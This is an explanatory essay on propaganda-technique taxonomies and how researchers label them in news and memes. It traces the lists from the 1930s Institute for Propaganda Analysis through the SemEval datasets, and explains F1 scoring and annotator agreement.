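# Propaganda technique labels and the detection of manipulative AI-generated memes

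## What is a propaganda technique, and what does a label say?

Propaganda is communication designed to shape an audience's opinions or actions towards a goal set by its author. Governments, parties, companies and campaign groups produce it in speeches, posters, films and, more recently, memes, which are images with short text that people share online. A propaganda technique is a rhetorical or psychological device that recurs in such material, such as calling an opponent names or frightening the audience. Scholars have compiled lists of these techniques since the 1930s, and since 2019 computer scientists have used such lists to train software to look for the techniques in news articles and memes. Recent papers often call them "persuasion techniques".

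Definitions of propaganda differ mainly in what they stress. The political scientist Lasswell (1927), in *The Theory of Political Propaganda*, called it "the management of collective attitudes by the manipulation of significant symbols". A symbol here is anything with a standard meaning in a group, such as a phrase or a clenched fist, and Lasswell counted pictures and music among its possible forms. Jowett and O'Donnell (2015), in *Propaganda & Persuasion*, stress purpose, defining propaganda as a "deliberate, systematic attempt" to influence what people perceive, think and do, so that their response serves the propagandist. Persuasion, in their sense, tries to satisfy the needs of both sides, whereas the audience of propaganda may gain nothing. They try to use the word "propaganda" neutrally, and cite a British Library exhibition that included campaigns on disease and road safety.

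Disinformation is a narrower idea than propaganda because it requires falsehood. In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) follow what they describe as a fairly stable consensus among scholars that misinformation misleads, whether or not the speaker intends it to, while disinformation is intended to deceive. Propaganda can promote either, or neither. A news outlet that reports crimes by white citizens as "crime" and crimes by immigrants as "immigrant crime" may print nothing untrue and still steer its readers' attention. Jowett and O'Donnell class John Ford's wartime film *The Battle of Midway* as propaganda, even though it showed real combat and did not hide its source, because Ford added scenes of a family at home to strengthen American resolve. They also describe a Soviet disinformation campaign that blamed the United States for creating the AIDS virus, a story that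 reached news media in more than 60 countries.

Some legal texts define propaganda more narrowly. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) quotes a Joint Declaration that reserves "disinformation" for statements the speaker knows, or should know, to be false, and applies "propaganda" to statements that show "a reckless disregard for verifiable information". Ford's film would hardly count as propaganda under that definition. Research on technique labels uses the wider sense, in which a true statement can be propaganda.

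Much of that research builds on a list by Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*. They defined eighteen techniques and illustrated most of them with a line of text. Three of them look like this:

- Name calling attaches to its object a label that the audience fears or hates, or one that it loves: "Bush the Lesser."
- An appeal to fear builds support for an idea by stirring up anxiety about the alternative: "stop those refugees; they are terrorists."
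- The black-and-white fallacy presents two options as the only ones when more exist: "There is no alternative to war."

A taxonomy is a fixed list of techniques with definitions. A technique label is a claim that a text, image or meme uses one of those techniques. In text, annotators usually attach the label to a span, the stretch of words in which the technique appears. The average span in the 2019 news corpus was 47 characters long, less than half the length of an average sentence.

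Da San Martino and colleagues kept only techniques that an annotator can judge from the article itself. They left out card stacking, the one-sided selection of facts, because an annotator would need outside sources to see what the writer had omitted. A label therefore describes an article's rhetoric, not its accuracy, though this separation is imperfect. Whether there is an alternative to a particular war is a question of fact, so an annotator who marks the claim that there is none as a black-and-white fallacy is either drawing on background knowledge or assuming that some alternative always exists.

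### Four separate questions

People easily confuse the question of whether an item uses a propaganda technique with three others: whether the item is propaganda, whether it is false, and whether an AI system made it. The last question concerns provenance, meaning where an item came from. Some invented cases show how much the answers to these questions can differ.

A football supporter texts a friend, "The clowns lost again." The message contains name calling, but a person typed it, the team did lose, and the supporter has no one to persuade.

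A residents' association that wants a new bridge hands out a leaflet written by one of its members. The leaflet has a table of correct travel times and doesn't mention the bridge's cost. It is propaganda, but it contains nothing false and uses none of the eighteen techniques, because the manipulation consists of leaving out the cost. The leaflet would get a label under a list that included card stacking, so the answer to the first question always depends on the list in use.

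A museum caption with a mistyped date is false, but the answers to the other three questions are no. If a teacher uses an image generator to make an accurate drawing of the water cycle, the drawing is AI-generated, but the other three answers are again no.

All four answers can also be yes. For example, a campaign worker might use an image generator to show a rival candidate embracing a dictator he never met, and add the words "Judge him by his friends."

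Researchers have not settled on how to get from a technique label to a judgment that an item is propaganda. Da San Martino and colleagues list the marks of propaganda as a persuasive function, a sizable audience, the agenda of a specific group, and faulty reasoning or emotional appeals. A technique label bears directly only on the last of these. Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes*, labelled 950 memes with 22 techniques but did not mark any meme as propaganda, because they would have had to determine its intent. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026), in *ProBel*, a collection of Arabic and English news sentences and social media posts, instead count an item as propagandistic if it has at least one technique. Under that rule, the football message is propaganda and the bridge leaflet is not. The rule also makes 63.7% of their Arabic items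 and 28.0% of their English ones propagandistic, but these figures are better read as the share of items with at least one technique.

Finding a propaganda technique in an item is weak grounds for calling the item false, though false material uses much of the same rhetoric. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compares a list of 23 techniques from news with 48 strategies found in misinformation that fact-checkers had examined. Twenty of the 23 techniques have a full or partial counterpart among the strategies. But fact-checked misinformation often also degrades or fakes evidence, while the news techniques describe rhetoric "which need not be false".

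Ordinary readers tend to confuse whether content is false with whether AI wrote it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income. The only difference between the two groups was that half saw a note at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated the article. Those who saw the note rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale than those who didn't. The effect is small, but the note gave no information about the article's accuracy.

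In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 participants posts that paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. When AI labels were in use, participants got better at rejecting false claims with AI-generated images, judging these posts correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. They also became more doubtful of true claims with AI-generated images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images. Participants were treating the AI label as a sign that the claim was false, although it only describes how the image was made. Readers could make a similar mistake with a technique label by taking it as a sign that a meme's claim is false.

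### How researchers score a system that gives several labels

Most memes use more than one technique. Those collected by Dimitrov and colleagues used 2.61 techniques on average and eight at most, and 36 memes used none. Finding the techniques is therefore a multi-label classification task, in which each item may receive several labels or none. With 22 techniques, the system makes 22 yes-or-no decisions about every meme.

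Counting correct decisions would be a poor way to grade it. If 5 memes in 100 use a technique, a system that never assigns the label is right 95 times. Researchers look instead at precision, the share of the assigned labels that are correct, and recall, the share of the labels in the answer key that the system found. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

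F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. A system with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.18.

With several labels, someone has to decide how to combine the results. Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all labels and computes a single score. Macro-F1 computes a score for each label and averages them, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose that 50 of 100 memes use name calling and 5 use bandwagon, the technique of urging people to join in because everyone else is doing so. Two invented systems label them:

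| System and label | Correct | Wrongly assigned | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, name calling | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 |
| A, bandwagon | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.00 |
| A, pooled (micro-F1) | 45 | 5 | 10 | 0.86 |
| B, name calling | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0.67 |
| B, bandwagon | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| B, pooled (micro-F1) | 34 | 11 | 21 | 0.68 |

System A finds none of the bandwagon memes, but its micro-F1 is still 0.86 because 50 of the 55 labels in the answer key are name calling. Its macro-F1 is 0.45, the average of 0.90 for name calling and 0.00 for bandwagon. System B has a lower micro-F1, at 0.68, but a higher macro-F1, at 0.73. Which system is better depends on whether the user cares about performance on most of the labels or on every technique in the list.

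Macro-F1 also has a weakness, because a single error on a rare technique can change it substantially. If system B misses one more bandwagon meme, its macro-F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.67, while one more missed case of name calling barely changes it. Real collections are more uneven than this example. In the news corpus of Da San Martino and colleagues, loaded language (emotionally charged wording) appears 2,547 times and straw man (distorting an opponent's position) appears 15 times. Dimitrov and colleagues collected 950 memes, of which 602 contain smears (attacks on someone's reputation) and 5 contain bandwagon. They tested their systems on 200 of these memes, which would include about one bandwagon case if the split were proportional.

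In their results, a baseline that answers "Smears" for every meme gets a micro-F1 of 29.04 but a macro-F1 of only 3.12, on a scale from 0 to 100, because macro-F1 averages its one decent score with 21 zeros. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. VisualBERT, which takes in text and image together, scored 48.34 on micro-F1 against 37.71 for BERT, which reads only the text, but BERT scored higher on macro-F1, by 15.62 to 11.87. Someone who saw only one of the two measures would get the wrong idea of how much the image helped.

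### Agreement beyond chance

All these scores assume an answer key, and the key comes from human annotators, who do not always agree. The plain percentage of matching decisions flatters them when a label is rare. Suppose two annotators each assign bandwagon to 5% of memes, entirely at random. They will still match on 90.5% of the memes, mostly because both said no. Chance-corrected measures subtract this expected agreement and divide what is left by the most that it could have been:

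(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If the two annotators matched on 95% of the memes, the corrected value would be only about 0.47. Cohen's kappa follows this formula for two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha extends it to more annotators and can handle several labels per item, which is why Dimitrov and colleagues chose it for memes. Gamma suits text in which annotators must find the span as well as name the technique, because it also measures disagreement about where a technique begins and ends. Values of different measures are not directly comparable, and Da San Martino and colleagues note that gamma is a pessimistic measure.

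### The question

Researchers made these lists for speeches and news text written by people, and have begun applying them to machine output. *When Agents Persuade* (2026), a study of the rhetoric that language models generate, uses a detector trained on the 2019 news corpus to identify six techniques. AI systems now also make memes, including war memes in 2026, and a meme's manipulation may lie in how it combines text and image. Can people and machines still apply the old categories correctly to such material, and learn something useful by doing so?

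## Where did the lists of techniques come from?

Today's lists come partly from an adult education programme of the 1930s and partly from textbooks on argument. The best-known early list came from the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which operated in New York from 1937 to 1942. It was run by Clyde Miller, a former newspaper reporter who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College, and the department-store owner Edward Filene provided its initial funding. In the first volume of its newsletters, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1938) named three ways to deal with propaganda: suppress it, answer it with counterpropaganda, or "analyze it and try to see how much truth there is in it." It chose analysis because citizens of a democracy have to make up their own minds and rely on newspapers and other authorities for most of what they know.

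### Seven devices for citizens

In a 1937 newsletter called "How to Detect Propaganda", the Institute described seven devices:

- Name calling gives a person or idea a bad label.
- Glittering generalities tie a programme to "virtue words" such as freedom or honour.
- Transfer carries the prestige of something the audience reveres, such as a flag or a church, over to something the propagandist wants them to accept. It can also carry over disapproval.
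- Testimonial has a respected or hated person declare that something is good or bad.
- Plain folks presents the speaker as an ordinary person like the audience.
- Card stacking selects, inflates, plays down or invents facts to make the best or worst possible case.
- Bandwagon tells the members of a group that everyone like them has already joined in.

Some of these definitions referred to what happens in the audience's minds. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024) quotes the Institute's 1939 definition of name calling as giving an idea a bad label and so "rejecting and condemning it without examining the evidence." The modern definition keeps the label but drops the part about evidence. This makes it easier to apply, because an annotator can see a label on the page but can't see whether readers examined the evidence.

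The devices were classroom tools. The Institute told each member of a discussion group to keep a workbook, paste in editorials, cartoons and advertisements, underline words and phrases, and note how the author had used them for propaganda. Two or three members could also watch a debate from a corner of the room and report which devices the other members had used. More than 400 high schools, colleges and universities took part in a trial of the study programme.

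The fullest worked example was *The Fine Art of Propaganda* (1939), which the sociologists Alfred McClung Lee and Elizabeth Briant Lee edited for the Institute. It analysed the radio talks of Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan with an audience of millions, who by then was attacking Jews and communists on air. The editors gave each device a small icon, such as a thumbs-down sign for name calling and an old shoe for plain folks, and placed the icons in the text of his talks where the devices occurred. A priest uses transfer when he tells listeners that a political programme is their Christian duty, because he is lending the church's authority to the programme. If he calls its opponents communists, he is using name calling. Eighty years later, annotators marked news articles for machine learning in much the same way.

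The Institute also applied the devices to foreign propaganda. Its newsletter treated Joseph Goebbels's speeches after the 1939 invasion of Poland as card stacking, according to American Journalism's *Author Interview* with a historian of the Institute.

### Rival ways to classify

In *Prophets of Deceit* (1949), Leo Löwenthal and Norbert Guterman sorted propaganda by theme rather than by device. They studied the speeches and writings of American agitators, including Coughlin, and found 21 recurring themes. The agitator tells his listeners that they have always been cheated, that a conspiracy is responsible, and that the enemy is both terrifying and weak. He presents himself as both an ordinary man and a persecuted hero. Löwenthal and Guterman read these themes as answers to a discontent that the audience already felt, so their categories connect the message to the people who respond to it,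 which a list of devices doesn't do. But a theme may run through a whole speech, and finding it takes interpretation.

In *Propaganda* (1962, in English from 1965), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul moved further away from analysing single messages. He contrasted political propaganda, which an organisation directs, with sociological propaganda, which spreads through a way of life without a plan. He also contrasted agitation with integration, which makes people fit in; vertical propaganda from a leader with horizontal propaganda inside a group; and irrational propaganda with rational propaganda, which may consist of accurate facts and figures. These categories describe campaigns and societies. An annotator judging one paragraph or meme could seldom apply them, because it doesn't show who organised it or what else the audience hears.

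### What critics said about device-spotting

Critics objected to the Institute's work while it was still operating. The historian J. Michael Sproule records in *Propaganda and Democracy* (1997) the complaint that it bred "a destructive skepticism" instead of reflection. Other critics pointed out that one message often fits several devices, and that the devices ignore differences within the audience and the speaker's credibility. The sociologist William Garber wrote in 1942 that "understanding does not necessarily follow the breaking-down of a statement" (quoted in *Glittering Generalities*, Bauer's 2024 critical history based on the Institute's archives).

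In a 1939 lecture in New York, Miller argued that analysis does less harm than the alternatives. *Fighting disinformation with media literacy—in 1939* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2018) quotes him as saying that suppression is unconstitutional, that counterpropaganda "often intensifies cleavages", and that analysis "cannot hurt propaganda for a cause that we consider 'good.'" The Institute also told readers to examine their own reactions and to find the facts before reaching a conclusion, so it never offered the seven devices as a complete method.

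This answers only part of the criticism. A speaker can use the flag to promote a good cause or a bad one, and the label is Transfer both times, so the Institute relied on politics to tell them apart. Bauer shows that the first newsletter called propaganda good if it conformed to "American principles of democracy", and that the Institute understood those principles in a progressive way, while Americans were fighting over labour rights and racial equality. Bauer also applies the devices to the Institute itself, arguing that it used "democracy" as a glittering generality and that its appeals to science were a case of Transfer. Filene had written to Miller in June 1937 that his future contributions would be limited if the movement turned out to be largely "scientific" and not real counterpropaganda. Other historians are kinder to the Institute. Schiffrin (2022), in *Fighting Disinformation in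 the 1930s*, treats it as an influential early attempt at media literacy education. The Institute closed in January 1942, a few weeks after the United States entered the war, explaining that in wartime people could easily misunderstand or misuse dispassionate analysis of all sides' propaganda.

The Institute's critics worried that teaching people to spot techniques would make them distrust everything, but they had no experiments to cite. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* reports one with 749 American adults. Some of them learned about 13 groups of persuasion strategies and practised finding them, and then everyone rated true and false claims. Average belief in the true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 on a seven-point scale in all five groups of participants. The lesson did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true from false claims overall,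 though it helped with unfamiliar ones. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was easier to mislead. When the researchers taught it the strategies without adding that persuasion does not prove a claim false, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82. The critics' worry was reasonable, but a short lesson does not have to make people generally distrustful.

### Rebuilding the list for machine learning

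Before 2019, most researchers who trained software to find propaganda worked with whole articles. They rarely had judgments of individual articles, so they gave each article the label of its outlet. This saved work but mislabelled some articles. Da San Martino and colleagues point out that propagandistic outlets sometimes run objective stories to gain credibility, and respected outlets sometimes run articles that push an agenda. Dimitrov and colleagues recount that a model trained on one early collection labelled this way did well only on articles from outlets it had already seen. They add that work on a second collection suggested such a model may learn to recognise an outlet's style instead of propaganda.

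In preliminary tests, Da San Martino and colleagues found that the average annotator was unlikely to call a text propaganda if it agreed with the annotator's own beliefs. They therefore had six people from a professional annotation company mark particular techniques in particular stretches of text, instead of judging whole articles. They hoped this would also make automatic systems easier to understand, because a system that points to a phrase and names a technique gives readers a reason they can check.

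They collected 451 articles from outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had classed as propagandistic or not. Two teams each annotated about half. In each team, two annotators first worked through every article separately, using a flowchart of questions that began by separating logical fallacies from emotional appeals. They then met with a third person, the consolidator, to go through all the marked passages and settle on a final version. The annotators had agreed poorly at first, mostly because one had missed a passage that the other had marked, so this second stage was necessary. The work took 395 hours and produced 7,485 marked instances of the techniques.

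| Technique (2019) | What the writer does | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Uses emotionally charged words | 2,547 |
| Name calling or labelling | Attaches a label that the audience hates or loves | 1,294 |
| Repetition | Repeats a message until the audience accepts it | 767 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Makes something seem larger or smaller than it is | 571 |
| Doubt | Questions someone's credibility | 562 |
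| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Stirs up anxiety about the alternative | 367 |
| Flag-waving | Plays on national or group feeling | 330 |
| Causal oversimplification | Names one cause where there are several | 233 |
| Slogans | Uses a brief, striking phrase | 172 |
| Appeal to authority | Offers an authority's support as the only evidence | 169 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | Presents two options as the only ones | 134 |
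| Thought-terminating cliché | Closes discussion with a stock phrase, such as "it is what it is" | 95 |
| Whataboutism | Accuses the opponent of hypocrisy and leaves the argument unanswered | 76 |
| Reductio ad Hitlerum | Condemns an idea because a hated group likes it | 66 |
| Red herring | Brings in irrelevant material | 48 |
| Bandwagon | Urges people to join because everyone else is | 17 |
| Obfuscation, vagueness or confusion | Uses deliberately unclear words | 17 |
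| Straw man | Refutes a distorted version of the opponent's position | 15 |

The first two rows make up just over half of the corpus. The count for repetition is inflated because the annotators marked the original phrase as well as each repeat.

Outlet labels still determined which articles went into the corpus. Of the 451 articles, 372 came from outlets classed as propagandistic, and one website, Freedom Outpost, supplied 133. The examples used to train software to recognize techniques such as straw men and slogans therefore came largely from articles that a handful of English-language sites published between 2017 and early 2019.

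### From 18 techniques to 14, 22, 23 and 25

The list began to change within a year. The 2019 corpus became the basis of a task at SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same problem. Some techniques had only 15 or 17 examples, which would have given the teams' systems little to learn from. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, therefore stopped treating the four rarest as separate categories. They merged straw man and red herring with whataboutism, since all three divert attention from the argument, and bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum, since both judge an idea by who likes it. They dropped obfuscation because it fitted nowhere, which left 14 techniques.

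The categories were merged for statistical reasons, but merging them loses information that a reader might want. In the 2020 version, "Everyone is voting for her" and "the Nazis wanted this too" get the same label, although the first makes an idea attractive and the second makes it repellent. Merging also hides how few examples of each technique there are in the data.

For memes, Dimitrov and colleagues restored all 18 techniques in 2021 and added four more: smears, glittering generalities, transfer, and appeal to strong emotions. They used the last two only for images. Glittering generalities and transfer were two of the Institute's devices that researchers had left out of the news list.

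The next revision came with SemEval-2023, which covered news in nine languages. Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023), in *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques*, set out guidelines for annotators, which the European Commission's research service published. The new list had 23 techniques in six groups:

- Attack on reputation turns from the topic to the people involved.
- Justification backs a statement with an explanation or an appeal, for example to authority or fear.
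- Simplification leaves out causes, consequences or choices.
- Distraction leads the reader away from the main topic.
- Call urges the reader to act or think in a certain way.
- Manipulative wording works through the choice of words.

The 2023 list includes all 18 techniques from 2019, several under new names. The black-and-white fallacy became "false dilemma or no choice", the thought-terminating cliché became "conversation killer", bandwagon became "appeal to popularity" and reductio ad Hitlerum became "guilt by association". Five entries are new. One, "appeal to hypocrisy", seems to have been split off from whataboutism, which the 2019 list defined as a charge of hypocrisy. The 2023 list puts appeal to hypocrisy among the attacks on reputation and keeps whataboutism as a distraction. Another, "consequential oversimplification", was added alongside causal oversimplification and covers slippery-slope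 arguments, such as the claim that one limit on free speech will end in a totalitarian state. The other three are "questioning the reputation", "appeal to values" and "appeal to time", the claim that the moment to act is now.

Researchers can also use the groups to handle rare techniques. If they have few examples of straw man, they can report results for distraction as a whole and still keep the separate label in the data, which the 2020 mergers did not allow. In *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Persuasion Techniques* (2024), Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues reused the 23 techniques unchanged for news in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Portuguese and Slovene.

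Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task*, added two techniques to the list, bringing it to 25, and applied it to parliamentary debates and social media posts in five Slavic languages. The first was appeal to pity, or seeking agreement through sympathy, which they classed as distraction. The second was false equivalence, or treating two unlike things as alike, which they classed as simplification. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, used the same 25 to label 222 documents in Bulgarian, Polish and Russian. False equivalence was the rarest label, with 74 instances, compared with 1,110 of loaded language.

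The 2019 list left out card stacking because of a rule against using outside knowledge. Adding false equivalence also stretches that rule. Piskorski and colleagues write in 2026 that seeing through a false equivalence takes "a deep understanding of the underlying issues". If annotators may use that much background knowledge, there is less reason to leave out card stacking.

Piskorski and colleagues also mention a 15-technique version for diplomats' tweets and, in their 2026 paper, a separate list of 11 manipulation techniques for Polish disinformation. Two studies of "persuasion techniques" may therefore be counting different things.

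### What became of the seven devices

Compared by definition, the devices of 1937 correspond to the later labels as follows:

| Device (1937) | News list, 2019 (18) | Meme list, 2021 (22) | Slavic list, 2025 (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name calling | Name calling or labelling, now including flattering labels | The same | The same |
| Glittering generalities | No label of its own; partly loaded language and flattering labels | Glittering generalities | Closest is appeal to values |
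| Transfer | No label of its own; partly reductio ad Hitlerum and flag-waving | Transfer, for images only | Partly guilt by association and flag-waving |
| Testimonial | Inside appeal to authority | Inside appeal to authority | Closest is appeal to authority |
| Plain folks | None | None | None |
| Card stacking | Left out on purpose; partly exaggeration or minimisation | Partly exaggeration or minimisation | Partly exaggeration or minimisation |
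| Bandwagon | Bandwagon | Bandwagon | Appeal to popularity |

Only name calling and bandwagon have kept their own labels throughout, except that bandwagon lost its label for a time in the 2020 merger. Plain folks has no successor. If a millionaire candidate posed in overalls on a borrowed tractor, the Institute's students could have named the technique, but an annotator today would have to use a neighbouring label or none. Most of the labels that researchers have added since 1937 concern faulty arguments, such as the straw man, the red herring and the false dilemma, which the Institute covered little.

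### A list compiled from books

Da San Martino and colleagues selected the techniques in the 2019 list from earlier writing. They note that Miller listed seven techniques, the philosopher Anthony Weston at least 24 and Wikipedia 69, and that the counts differ mainly because some authors leave techniques out or define them broadly enough to include others. Their sources included Miller's 1939 address, Weston's *A Rulebook for Arguments*, a law review article on comparisons with Hitler, a conference paper on translating advertising slogans and a master's thesis about brainwashing in group training courses. For the two techniques added in 2025, Piskorski and colleagues refer to a website on logical fallacies.

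Techniques are on these lists because earlier authors described them and annotators can find them in a text. None of the lists began with an experiment that tested which techniques change people's minds. A label is therefore not evidence that a passage persuaded anyone, and the number of labels in an article does not measure how persuasive the article is.

Researchers can also build a list from the material itself. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* lists 48 strategies drawn from 214,646 claims in 51 languages. A language model described the persuasion tactics in the claims, and two researchers condensed the roughly 28,000 resulting codes into the strategies. The researchers still relied on existing theories of influence to arrange the strategies into groups. The list shows which strategies are common in claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, but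 not which ones work.

Compiling the lists from such varied sources also mixed different kinds of techniques. Straw man and causal oversimplification are errors of reasoning, appeal to fear and flag-waving target emotions, and repetition and slogans are stylistic devices that can also appear in a sound argument. As a result, the categories overlap. A passage that casts doubt on a politician often does so through name calling or loaded language, and may carry all three labels. The six groups of 2023 reduce some of this confusion because, under their definitions, a call or manipulative wording is not an argument in itself.

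The kinds also differ in how much an annotator has to know. An annotator can recognise loaded language from a single charged word, and the average span for that label in the 2019 corpus was 24 characters. To recognise a straw man, the annotator must know what the opponent actually said, which may appear many paragraphs earlier or in another document. Piskorski and colleagues listed straw man among the techniques their annotators had found hardest to detect reliably, together with whataboutism, red herring, false equivalence, oversimplification and obfuscation.

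## How was the list adapted to memes?

For their 2021 list, Dimitrov and colleagues kept all 18 news techniques and added four. They kept the full set although a meme, with a picture and a line or two of text, has much less room than a news article to misstate an opponent's position and then refute it. The memes they collected averaged 18 words. For the four additions, they drew on an article about war and the media, which discussed smears, and on a study of a Malaysian newspaper, which used a list of seven techniques.

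### The 22 labels

Annotators could apply the first 20 labels below to a meme's text or its image, but the last two only to its image.

| Label | What the maker of the meme does |
|---|---|
| Loaded language | Chooses words with a strong emotional charge, good or bad |
| Name calling or labelling | Gives the target a label that the audience hates, fears or admires |
| Doubt | Questions whether someone or something is credible |
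| Exaggeration or minimisation | Makes a thing look bigger, better, worse or more trivial than it is |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Wins support for an idea by making the alternative frightening |
| Slogans | Uses a short, striking phrase, sometimes with a stereotype in it |
| Whataboutism | Accuses an opponent of hypocrisy and leaves the argument unanswered |
| Flag-waving | Plays on feeling for a nation or other group to justify something |
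| Straw man | Swaps an opponent's claim for a similar one and refutes that |
| Causal oversimplification | Blames one cause, person or group when there are several causes |
| Appeal to authority | Treats a claim as true because an expert, or a celebrity, said so |
| Thought-terminating cliché | Ends discussion with a stock phrase |
| Black-and-white fallacy or dictatorship | Offers two choices when there are more, or dictates a single one |
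| Reductio ad Hitlerum | Discredits an idea by linking it to people the audience despises |
| Repetition | Says the same thing again and again until people accept it |
| Obfuscation, vagueness or confusion | Stays unclear on purpose, so that readers supply their own meaning |
| Red herring | Brings in something irrelevant to draw attention away |
| Bandwagon | Tells people to join in because everyone else has |
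| Smears | Attacks the reputation of a person or group |
| Glittering generalities | Attaches valued words or symbols, such as freedom, to a person or cause |
| Appeal to (strong) emotions | Uses an image with a strong emotional charge |
| Transfer | Projects the good or bad qualities of one thing onto another |

Appeal to (strong) emotions is defined almost identically to loaded language, except that it concerns images rather than words, so it makes sense to reserve the label for images. Restricting Transfer to images is harder to justify. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis found Transfer in radio talks, and the 2021 guidelines describe the technique as only "often highly visual". If a caption calls a tax cut "as American as baseball", an annotator who reads only the text cannot label it Transfer and has to choose a similar label, such as flag-waving.

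Smears is the broadest label on the list. Most of the definitions describe a method, such as swapping one claim for another, but the definition of Smears describes an aim, damaging a reputation. It adds only that the author does this with "negative propaganda", which is circular. Any method of attack can therefore qualify, and the label doesn't identify which one a meme uses. In the 2021 collection, 256 of the 347 memes labeled Name calling were also labeled Smears, as were 75 of the 95 labeled Transfer.

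### Which memes they included

Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021) found the memes by using their own Facebook accounts to follow 26 public groups in 2020, as they report in *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, a paper for a competition on the same memes. Of these, 23 groups ranged from left to right and discussed American and Canadian politics, including gun control. The other three covered more general subjects such as health, vaccines and gender equality.

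They defined a meme as a "photograph style image with a short text on top of it" and removed 111 items that did not fit. They excluded cartoons, diagrams, graphs, tables, and items with only text or only an image. They also excluded blocks of text on a single-colour background, because the image added no information. Because they excluded cartoons, the dataset lacks examples of drawn propaganda, which image generators can now produce as easily as photographic scenes.

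Dimitrov and colleagues also told annotators to filter out memes that contained no propaganda technique. Some remained, so 36 of the final 950 memes have no label. The other 96% have at least one, but this figure doesn't show how common the techniques are on Facebook, because the researchers had selected memes that contained them.

### Text first, then the whole meme

Six people did the labelling, among them experienced researchers in language technology. After a round of practice, they worked in five phases:

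1. They filtered the memes and ran software that read the words off each image, then corrected its mistakes by hand. They also deleted usernames, logos, signatures and any words that belonged to the photographed scene, such as those on a demonstrator's banner.
2. Three annotators read the corrected text without seeing the image. Working separately, they marked spans and gave them any of the 20 labels that apply to text.
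3. All six met and discussed every text, even those on which the three had agreed. They could add a label that nobody had proposed or drop one that all three had chosen.
4. Three annotators looked at the whole meme, with the agreed text labels beside it, and searched for all 22 techniques.
5. All six met again to settle the final labels.

They threw out five memes on which they could not reach a conclusion.

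An example meme in *Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) shows how seeing the image can change which techniques a reader identifies. Its text reads "This is your child", then "This is your child on vaccines", then "PERIOD." A reader who has only the text can identify the last word as a thought-terminating cliché, and one who sees the whole meme can also identify causal oversimplification.

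The researchers wanted another phase in which annotators labelled the image alone, but they dropped the idea because the words are part of the picture and they had no practical way to hide them. As a result, their data cannot separate a photograph of a burning city, which may frighten people whatever the caption says, from one of an empty playground, which may frighten them only because of the caption. Annotators would add appeal to fear in phase 4 for both. In that phase, annotators also consider words on a banner inside the photograph, so some of what the image seems to add comes from writing.

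Dimitrov and colleagues started with the text, then gave annotators the agreed text labels so that they would concentrate on techniques that need the image instead of relabeling the text. But this order can also affect the result.

One problem is irony. Suppose a meme has the words "Our brilliant, tireless leader" over a photograph of a minister asleep in parliament. An annotator who reads only the words would probably choose loaded language or glittering generalities. When the annotator then sees the photograph, they recognize the praise as mockery and add smears. But the praise label stays, because in the procedure that Bassi and colleagues describe, every technique in the text also counts for the whole meme. The final labels then suggest that the meme both praises and attacks the minister.

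On a second look, annotators may also notice a technique in the text that they missed the first time, which would then count as something the image added. An annotator who has already interpreted the words may interpret the image to fit them, whereas someone scrolling through Facebook sees both at once. Nobody in either the 2021 project or its larger successor labelled the memes in the opposite order for comparison, so the size of these effects is unknown.

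### From 950 memes to 10,000

In *SemEval-2024 Task 4*, Dimitrov, Alam and colleagues (2024) enlarged the English collection to 10,000 memes for another competition. They kept the 22 labels and the rule about photographs, and added the war in Ukraine to the topics. They also collected 436 memes in Bulgarian, 259 in Macedonian and 120 in Arabic, which they kept secret from the competitors until the final test. They took some of the Macedonian and Arabic memes from Instagram because they could not find enough in Facebook groups.

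Their paper quotes a much wider definition of a meme by the communication scholar Limor Shifman, who treats it as a collection of related items that many people copy and alter as they pass them around. A single picture is only one member of that collection, but the annotators judged each picture by itself. If a joke depended on earlier versions of the same template, they had to know those versions already.

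The researchers no longer did the English labelling themselves. Bassi and colleagues report that one outside company labelled 9,000 memes and another labelled 1,000, at an average cost of $2.06 per meme. Two annotators labelled each meme separately, then settled the labels with a third person. An expert in argumentation rechecked about 100 finished memes a week, 1,661 in all, and met the annotators weekly to go through their mistakes. Bassi and colleagues say that annotators finished with the text and opened the image before discussing the text with anyone, but Dimitrov and colleagues describe separate discussions for the text and for the whole meme, as in 2021. The difference matters a little, because annotators who haven't yet discussed the text interpret the whole meme using their own reading of the text rather than an agreed one.

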